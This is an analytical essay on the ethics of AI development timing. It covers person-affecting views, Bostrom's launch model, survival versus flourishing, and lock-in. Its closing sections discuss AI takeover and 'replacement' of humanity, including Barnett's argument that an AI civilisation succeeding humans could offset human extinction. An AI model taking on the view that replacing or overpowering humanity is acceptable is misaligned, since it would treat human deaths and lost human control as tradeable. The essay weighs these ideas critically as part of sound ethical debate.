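On a person-affecting view, a major drawback of waiting is that people die in the meantime. Spending money on safety doesn't have this drawback. The main calculation in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives no weight to future generations, yet it justifies spending very large sums.

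US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US income per head of about $85,000 a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's income by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

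His main case has a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. On these figures, the best policy for people alive today is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent.

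Nobody knows the true figures, so Jones runs 10 million simulations that vary the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of national income. It is at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, giving modest weight to a future population the size of today's raises the best level from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

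The case for spending such large sums depends on the assumption that money can buy this much safety, which Jones chooses rather than measures. But the calculation shows that safety can matter even if we disregard future generations. Present people may have good reason to pay heavily for a safer launch even if they would lose too much by waiting long for one.

### Whose lives count, and how much?

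People's interests also conflict in Bostrom's model. If the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who can expect to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who can expect another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date.

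Bostrom considers an exception he calls the "full cup" view, on which living past about 70 adds little to a person's life. Older people would then gain little from a launch, while younger people could lose the years they still need for a full life, so a longer wait would be better. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue later years. Old age now brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine could prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

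A harder problem is who lives and who dies. Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. One reader pointed out online that the model would then favour a launch that killed 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years everyone has now.

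Readers also doubted that everyone would receive the treatment. If only one person in ten did and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would then raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives with nothing to gain. Such cases are a serious problem for using average life expectancy to guide policy. Giving priority to the worst off might reduce the problem, but it would have to apply to how the benefits are shared as well as to when to launch.

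### Objections to leaving out the future

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today". He accepts that Bostrom states this limit clearly, but he thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions while others use them to justify racing ahead with AI. He believes researchers are responsible for which questions they choose to answer first. Critics online added that the choice of view largely determines the result, because large risks will naturally seem acceptable if only present people's lifespans matter and only AI can extend them greatly.

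Bostrom replied to these critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. It might be one part of a more complex ethical view, or one party in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for different theories bargain over what to do. He thinks it is useful to work out separately what each theory implies, as he did for the opposite view in *Astronomical Waste*. The paper itself says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy. These points answer the charge that he has abandoned future generations, although people can easily repeat the comparison with surgery, for example, without the assumptions behind it.

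Another objection is that present people care about more than how long and how well they live. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Many want humanity to continue, or their children to have children. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

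In the online discussion, Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, governments spend much more on current services than on preventing climate change. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even a little concern for future generations makes a large difference. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people alive today do best by waiting 9.4 years. If they made the sacrifice, they could wait 19.6 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent. Bostrom's high acceptable risks therefore depend on giving future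 generations almost no weight.

Häggström also criticises the paper for leaving out consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he would still require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery strengthens his point, because doctors normally need a patient's permission even when an operation would greatly increase life expectancy. Likewise, a higher average lifespan could give people a reason to agree to the gamble without giving anyone the right to impose it on them.

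Some readers argued that Bostrom should have paid more attention to other ways of extending life, including cryonics, which means freezing people in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, but he thought few people would choose cryonics and noted that research on ageing has been slow. Others objected that a failed launch might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude. The model counts failure as the loss of all remaining years, so it understates the case for caution if failure could be worse than death.

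### The price of a year

In another online exchange, one participant suggested accepting an existential risk of about 0.1 per cent to avoid a year's delay in developing powerful AI. A second participant called this very aggressive and doubted that any government would knowingly accept such a risk to get the technology a year sooner. He guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01 per cent. The first said he was imagining a government that had already delayed AI for years to make it safer. Each further year would then carry roughly a 1 per cent chance of some shock that left AI under less careful control. The second agreed that 0.1 per cent made sense in that situation. The first added that, leaving such shocks aside, he would accept only about 0.002 per cent for a year's benefits.

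If a year's delay is justified by a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, a reduction of one percentage point justifies a delay of ten years. If 0.01 points is enough to justify a year, one point justifies 100 years, and if 0.002 points is enough, it justifies 500. Someone who counts everyone equally and expects a plateau of a billion years would accept a year's delay for a reduction of only about a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In Bostrom's basic timing model, by contrast, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2.4 percentage points when the risk is already low, or by about 0.7 points at the death rate people face today.

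## When does quality matter more than length?

The case for caution depends on the future being good on balance, and even a fairly small chance of a very bad future can overturn it.

### A small chance of a terrible future

Suppose humanity, if it survives, has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 1 unit a year and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −5 units a year. The expected value is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4 units a year, so survival is valuable in expectation. If the bad future is instead worth −10 units a year, the expected value is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1 units a year. Survival then makes things worse in expectation, even though the future will probably be good.

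The table is for a future of a million years and assumes that survival is nearly certain.

| | If the bad future is worth −5 a year | If it is worth −10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | +400,000 | −100,000 |
| Effect of doubling its length | +400,000 | −100,000 |
| Effect of one more percentage point of survival | +4,000 | −1,000 |
| Effect of making the bad future one percentage point less likely and the good one more likely | +60,000 | +110,000 |

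If good and bad futures last equally long, extra length magnifies the expected value but can't change its sign. But if the −5 future lasted twice as long as the good one, it would do as much harm as a −10 future as long as the good one, and survival would again be a loss.

Making the bad future less likely improves the result in both columns. One reader of Ord's chapter commented online that raising average quality is always an improvement, whereas a longer future is better only if it is good. Risk-averse people therefore have an extra reason to work on quality.

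*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering. One reader replied online that lives that are bad overall should be rare, unless somebody deliberately creates suffering as a threat, because people who can end their lives won't go on living in such conditions. But this argument doesn't cover beings who cannot end their lives, such as farm animals today.

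Animals also complicate the value curve. Ord says he wants to count their wellbeing but isn't sure the curve can do so cleanly. For example, a curve that includes humanity's effects on other species might not drop to zero when humanity dies out.

### Surviving and flourishing

If the future is good on balance, people can still choose between making it safer and making it better. MacAskill (2025) calls these aims surviving and flourishing in *Introducing Better Futures*. Surviving means avoiding any catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity survives, compared with the best feasible future. In his main example, which he says is close to his own views, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 per cent of the best feasible value.

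| | Chance of survival | Quality achieved | Expected share of the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Certain survival | 100 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Slightly better future | 80 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Future twice as good | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Best feasible future | 80 per cent | 100 per cent | 80 per cent |

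Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 100 per cent adds a quarter to the future's expected value, while raising the future's quality from 10 to 20 per cent of the maximum doubles it. MacAskill compares the largest possible gains, 2 percentage points from survival and 72 from quality, and concludes that the failure to flourish is 36 times as large a problem as the failure to survive.

The length of the future cancels out here, as it does in any comparison between safety and an enhancement. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, treats later risk the same way. If humanity has only a one in ten chance of surviving the centuries after this one, safety now and better quality both lose nine-tenths of their value. Thorstad's argument that continuing danger reduces the value of survival therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

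The factor of 36 is less informative than it looks, because it depends on how good the best feasible future is. Forethought defines that future as one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own expectations. If she learns that the best futures could be ten times better than she thought, while the likely ones stay the same, her estimate of the quality achieved falls from 10 to 1 per cent of the best feasible. The factor then rises from 36 to 396, although nobody has become better able to improve the future. Proportional gains avoid this problem, because making the likely future a tenth better is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80 to 88 per cent, however good the best feasible future is.

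### Which worlds need saving?

Survival and quality may also be correlated. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19 per cent of the best feasible value. A badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and would achieve 1 per cent. The averages are still 20 per cent for risk and 10 per cent for quality.

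But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The future she saves has an expected quality of only 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the average. In this example, removing all the risk raises the expected value from 9.62 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value, a gain of about 4 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

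Forethought also considers a case where the worlds in most danger are also the ones that could be most valuable. If computing is far more powerful than people expect, dangerous AI may arrive sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same resources. The supplement gives this case less weight because it isn't clear how strong either connection is.

### How much better could the future be?

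MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low estimate of quality elsewhere in the *Better Futures* series. They argue that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to aim for by default. Even a world like today's without its worst problems might fall far short of them.

Whether quality matters more than length depends partly on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may do the same. Many people would prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a one in 1,000 chance of ten years of the best possible experience. This suggests they don't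 think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than anything they know, although they may be unable to imagine it. The article takes no position, so MacAskill's 10 per cent is best treated as a guess.

It is also unclear how much anyone can raise that figure. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while few care how a distant civilisation will use other solar systems. One country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for settling space may need international agreement. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as survival.

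The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes how some longtermists have shifted their focus from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentrations of power. Its author finds the change confusing, since little has been written to justify it, and suspects that some of the reasons are sociological.

### Will improvements happen anyway?

MacAskill had raised many of these points in 2023, in comments on Ord's chapter. He objected that the term "existential risk" blurs the difference between a longer future and a better one. The future's length may be nearly all or nothing, since humanity will plausibly either die out within a thousand years or last for billions. But its average quality could fall anywhere between the best and the worst possible, so people who think only about drastic losses may overlook smaller improvements that are worth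 a great deal.

Ord replied that he sees reducing existential risk as raising the chance that the future continues, not simply as making it longer. He was most enthusiastic about reducing that risk, and enhancements came second. He still had doubts about enhancements because later generations might make them anyway.

MacAskill answered that later generations might not want to. He imagined one society controlled by people who value only pleasure and another controlled by people who value getting what one wants. Even if the first society produced more value, the second would have no reason to copy it. In his view, Ord's doubt is decisive only if future people will discover what is truly good and act on it.

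Ord said he might call permanent control by people with the wrong moral theory an existential catastrophe in its own right. If a lock-in is complete and its consequences are large enough, preventing it already counts as reducing existential risk. To show that enhancement is a separate aim from reducing existential risk, MacAskill would need an example where the loss is smaller or the lock-in is partial.

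*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a possible future in which different groups permanently control different parts of space, and only some use their share well. Suppose the groups that use their share well hold 10 per cent of all resources and the others produce nothing of value. Raising that 10 per cent to 11 would make the whole future a tenth more valuable without preventing any catastrophe.

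The article also describes a case where safety and quality conflict. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent worse for ever. Humanity would be certain to get 95 per cent of the future's full value, instead of having a 99 per cent chance of getting all of it. Someone who only minimised existential risk would choose the government and lose an expected 4 per cent of the full value, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion.

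The danger of lock-in would matter less if societies that survived nearly always became very good. One reason to expect this is that very rich people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak desire to do good might guide most of their spending. But they might have mistaken ideals, or a selfish desire that is never satisfied, such as the wish to be richer than everyone else. A dictator could also refuse to listen to moral arguments because he didn't want them to change his mind.

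Another objection is that nothing short of extinction affects the very distant future, because laws, empires and moral ideas all fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that advanced AI could make them last. An AI system that enforces a constitution could keep exact copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, which no human government can do. The distances between stars might also make settlements so easy to defend that the first division of space would be permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges a lasting lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but even a modest chance of lock-in would give people today some influence over the quality of the whole future.

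### Better lives without more lives

People who doubt that creating extra lives is valuable can still accept much of this argument. In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead argues that a loss could be enormous even if the same number of people exist, because their lives could be worse than they might have been.

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People are slightly better off for the next two centuries, but much worse off for many centuries afterwards. Because the choice changes who is born, it harms none of the later people if their lives are still worth living. Most people nevertheless think that the later people's low quality of life is a reason against the choice.

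The loss from a drop in quality depends on how long the drop lasts. Suppose a community's population stays the same, but quality rises 5 per cent above today's level for 200 years and then falls to half of today's level for 10,000 years. The community gains the equivalent of 10 years at today's level and loses the equivalent of 5,000. If the drop lasted 20,000 years, the community would lose the equivalent of 10,000.

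Beckstead generalises this into a Principle of Scale, according to which giving N times as many future people a better life is N times as important. If the future population is enormous and people today can affect how well its members live, improving their lives outweighs any short-term concern. This argument doesn't depend on a larger population being better, so it may provide no reason to prevent extinction.

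The principle is controversial. One commenter thought that the reasons for accepting it in ordinary cases might not apply to astronomical numbers, and that someone might accept it for people alive at the same time but not across different times. People who hold a strict person-affecting view also reject it here, but they then have to explain what is wrong with using up the resources.

### Waiting for a better future

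A society might delay an irreversible decision to make a better one, even if waiting didn't make it safer. Suppose a delay of d years makes every later year better by a fraction x. If quality of life eventually levels off far above today's level, the delay loses about d years at that higher level, and the improvement is worth x × T such years. The longest worthwhile delay is therefore about x × T years, just as it is q × T for a gain in survival.

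A 1 per cent improvement in a billion-year future would justify waiting about 10 million years. For larger improvements, the exact figure is x × T / (1 + x), where x is the proportional improvement and T is the length of the future, so a society that could double the quality of its future should be willing to give up half of its length. If waiting makes the future both 1 per cent better and 1 per cent more likely, the acceptable delay is about 2 per cent of its length. Because the acceptable delay grows with the length of the future, a longer future supports caution about quality as well as about survival.

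*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several ways to give people more time to think about decisions that may become permanent. Governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or require major treaties to come up for renewal. Agreements to slow the development of AI could also help.

In his exchange with Ord, MacAskill considered a much longer pause, in which humanity spends a thousand years thinking about its values before settling space. He estimated that rival civilisations could meanwhile take about a millionth of the available resources each year. Ord calculated that if civilisations typically arise a billion light years apart and spread at nearly the speed of light, the loss would be about one part in 300 million.

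| Cause of the loss | Share lost each year | Improvement that justifies a 1,000-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the universe | 1 in 5 billion | 0.00002 per cent |
| Rivals, on Ord's calculation | 1 in 300 million | 0.0003 per cent |
| Rivals, on MacAskill's estimate | 1 in a million | 0.1 per cent |

On any of these figures, a thousand years of thought would have to improve the future only slightly to be worth the delay. The risk of extinction during the pause matters much more. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of dying out during the thousand years, so its future would have to become about 2.7 times as good to compensate. At the same annual risk, a ten-year pause would need an improvement of only 1 per cent. The improvement counts only if it lasts and wouldn't have happened without the pause.

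### When extra people count for less

So far we have assumed that twice as many equally good lives are worth twice as much. Average views reject this assumption. One version adds up the average wellbeing at each moment, so a longer future is still better, but a larger population no longer makes it so. Another version considers the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and on that version length loses most of its importance too.

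Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far with an average wellbeing of 3, and 10 trillion more will live with an average of 6. The average across all lives is then about 5.97. Doubling the length of the future raises it by 0.015. Making every future life 1 per cent better raises it by 0.06, four times as much. Survival still matters, because extinction today would leave the average at 3. But a future a tenth as long would bring it to 5.73.

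Other theories give each extra person some value, but less the more people have already lived. Suppose, for example, that the future's value is its average wellbeing multiplied by the square root of the number of people who live in it. Doubling its length then raises its value by 41 per cent, while doubling everyone's wellbeing doubles its value.

This makes length less valuable but gives a society more reason to be cautious. A delay that removes 1 per cent of the future's years loses about half a per cent of its value, whereas extinction still loses all of it. A 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival would therefore justify a delay of about 20 million years in a billion-year future, twice the usual figure.

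An upper limit on value takes this further. Suppose that each million years of a good future closes half of the remaining gap to the limit. After 10 million years, the future has reached 99.9 per cent of the limit, and neither extra length nor better lives can add much. A society with a billion years ahead of it could justify waiting until fewer than 7 million remained if the wait raised its chance of survival by 1 per cent. MacAskill therefore lists a low upper limit among the views on which survival matters more than quality.

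Such a limit has some intuitive appeal. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of 100 billion happy and free people, with little suffering and a thriving natural environment. Few people would trade that world for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better.

But the article questions whether badness has a similar limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems far worse. Suppose one good world comes close to the upper limit on goodness, while suffering could fill all the roughly 10^22 star systems that humanity could reach. Then even a one in 10^22 chance of the worst outcome would offset nearly all the good that survival could bring, and any larger chance would make survival bad in expectation. Someone who adopts an upper limit to strengthen the case for survival may therefore end up with an argument against it.

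An upper limit on value might also make little practical difference. If the universe already contains a vast number of other beings, humanity can change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, so doubling humanity's contribution would nearly double its effect on the total. A theory with an upper limit would then have much the same practical implications as one that adds up wellbeing, although it would give more weight to losses than to gains.

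### If someone else fills the future

If humanity goes extinct, the future might still contain other intelligent life. Forethought considers it more likely than not that another species on Earth would evolve high intelligence during the hundreds of millions of years the planet remains habitable. It gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle the part of space humans would otherwise have settled.

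If each has an independent 50 per cent chance, the probability that somebody replaces humanity is 75 per cent. If the successors live as well as humans would have, extinction loses only a quarter of the future's expected value. MacAskill told Ord that someone could reasonably put each chance at 90 per cent, which would reduce the loss to 1 per cent. A late start would hardly change this, because a species that set out 100 million years after humanity could still reach 98 per cent as many galaxies.

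If others would replace humanity after its extinction, human survival is less valuable, but improving a future that humans control is just as important. Suppose humanity would produce 10 units of value a year and its successors 5. Saving humanity then adds only 5 units a year, but doubling the quality of a human future still adds 10. Ord thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect, and he designed his curve to measure only the value that humanity influences.

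An AI that caused human extinction could itself be humanity's successor. In an online discussion of Beckstead's essay, Brian Tomasik argued that AI systems would have their own plans to settle the galaxy, so work on AI affects the direction of the future more than whether there is one. Beckstead broadly agreed that AI belongs with questions of lock-in.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, uses a similar idea to argue for developing AI faster. He accepts that an asteroid could destroy the whole future of intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and build their own civilisation. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive today, but Bostrom's vast numbers of future lives would no longer count against it. Barnett would therefore weigh those 8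 billion deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point. If we count only deaths among 8 billion people, a ten-point reduction would save an expected 800 million lives and a one-point reduction 80 million. At today's death rate, about 62 million people die in one year and 620 million in ten, somewhat fewer than the nearly one billion he mentions. His two judgements still fit these figures if AI could prevent most of those deaths. One commenter doubted that it could do so quickly, because developing and approving a new drug takes many years. The commenter added that Barnett can't call the long-term harms unpredictable while treating the medical benefits as certain.

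A commenter called Denkenberger objected that replacement would matter in the long term unless the AI civilisation were almost exactly as valuable as the human one. In a future as large as Bostrom's, even a tiny difference in quality adds up to an enormous difference in total value. The table applies this to a billion-year plateau, assuming that humans will probably keep control permanently. It shows the longest delay worth accepting to make replacement one percentage point less likely.

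| Quality of the AI civilisation | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|
| As bad as a human future would be good | 20 million years |
| No value | 10 million years |
| Half as good as a human future | 5 million years |
| 99 per cent as good | 100,000 years |
| Equally good | None, apart from the harm to people alive today |

If the AI civilisation would be better than the human one, an impartial observer would count replacing humanity as a long-term gain. The deaths of everyone alive would still be a terrible harm, and many people think no such gain could justify it.

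Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger answered that even a very small chance of keeping control permanently would leave astronomical value at stake. He is right about the total, but delay also affects an astronomical amount of value. Suppose the AI civilisation would be half as good as a human one. If humans have a 1 per cent chance of keeping control permanently, making an early takeover one percentage point less likely justifies a delay of about 99,000 years. If the chance is one in a billion, which Denkenberger also mentioned, the same reduction in takeover risk justifies a delay of less than four days.

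Others replied that there might be no successor at all. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could look after themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop too. That would be much more like Barnett's asteroid than like a replacement.

If AI systems did survive, they might not be conscious, and on many theories a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would have no value. Barnett thinks this worry depends on wrongly treating living tissue as special, and that computers that were sophisticated enough could also have morally important minds. Dylan Richardson replied that even conscious AI systems might be very unlike people. They might have only brief bursts of experience, or suffer whenever they weren't receiving approval, and they might never build a civilisation.

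Nobody yet knows which of these descriptions is right, but that uncertainty doesn't make the expected loss zero. If an AI civilisation is equally likely to have no value or to be as good as a human one, its expected value is half that of a human one. Reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point would then justify the same 5 million years of delay as if the AI civilisation were certain to be half as good.
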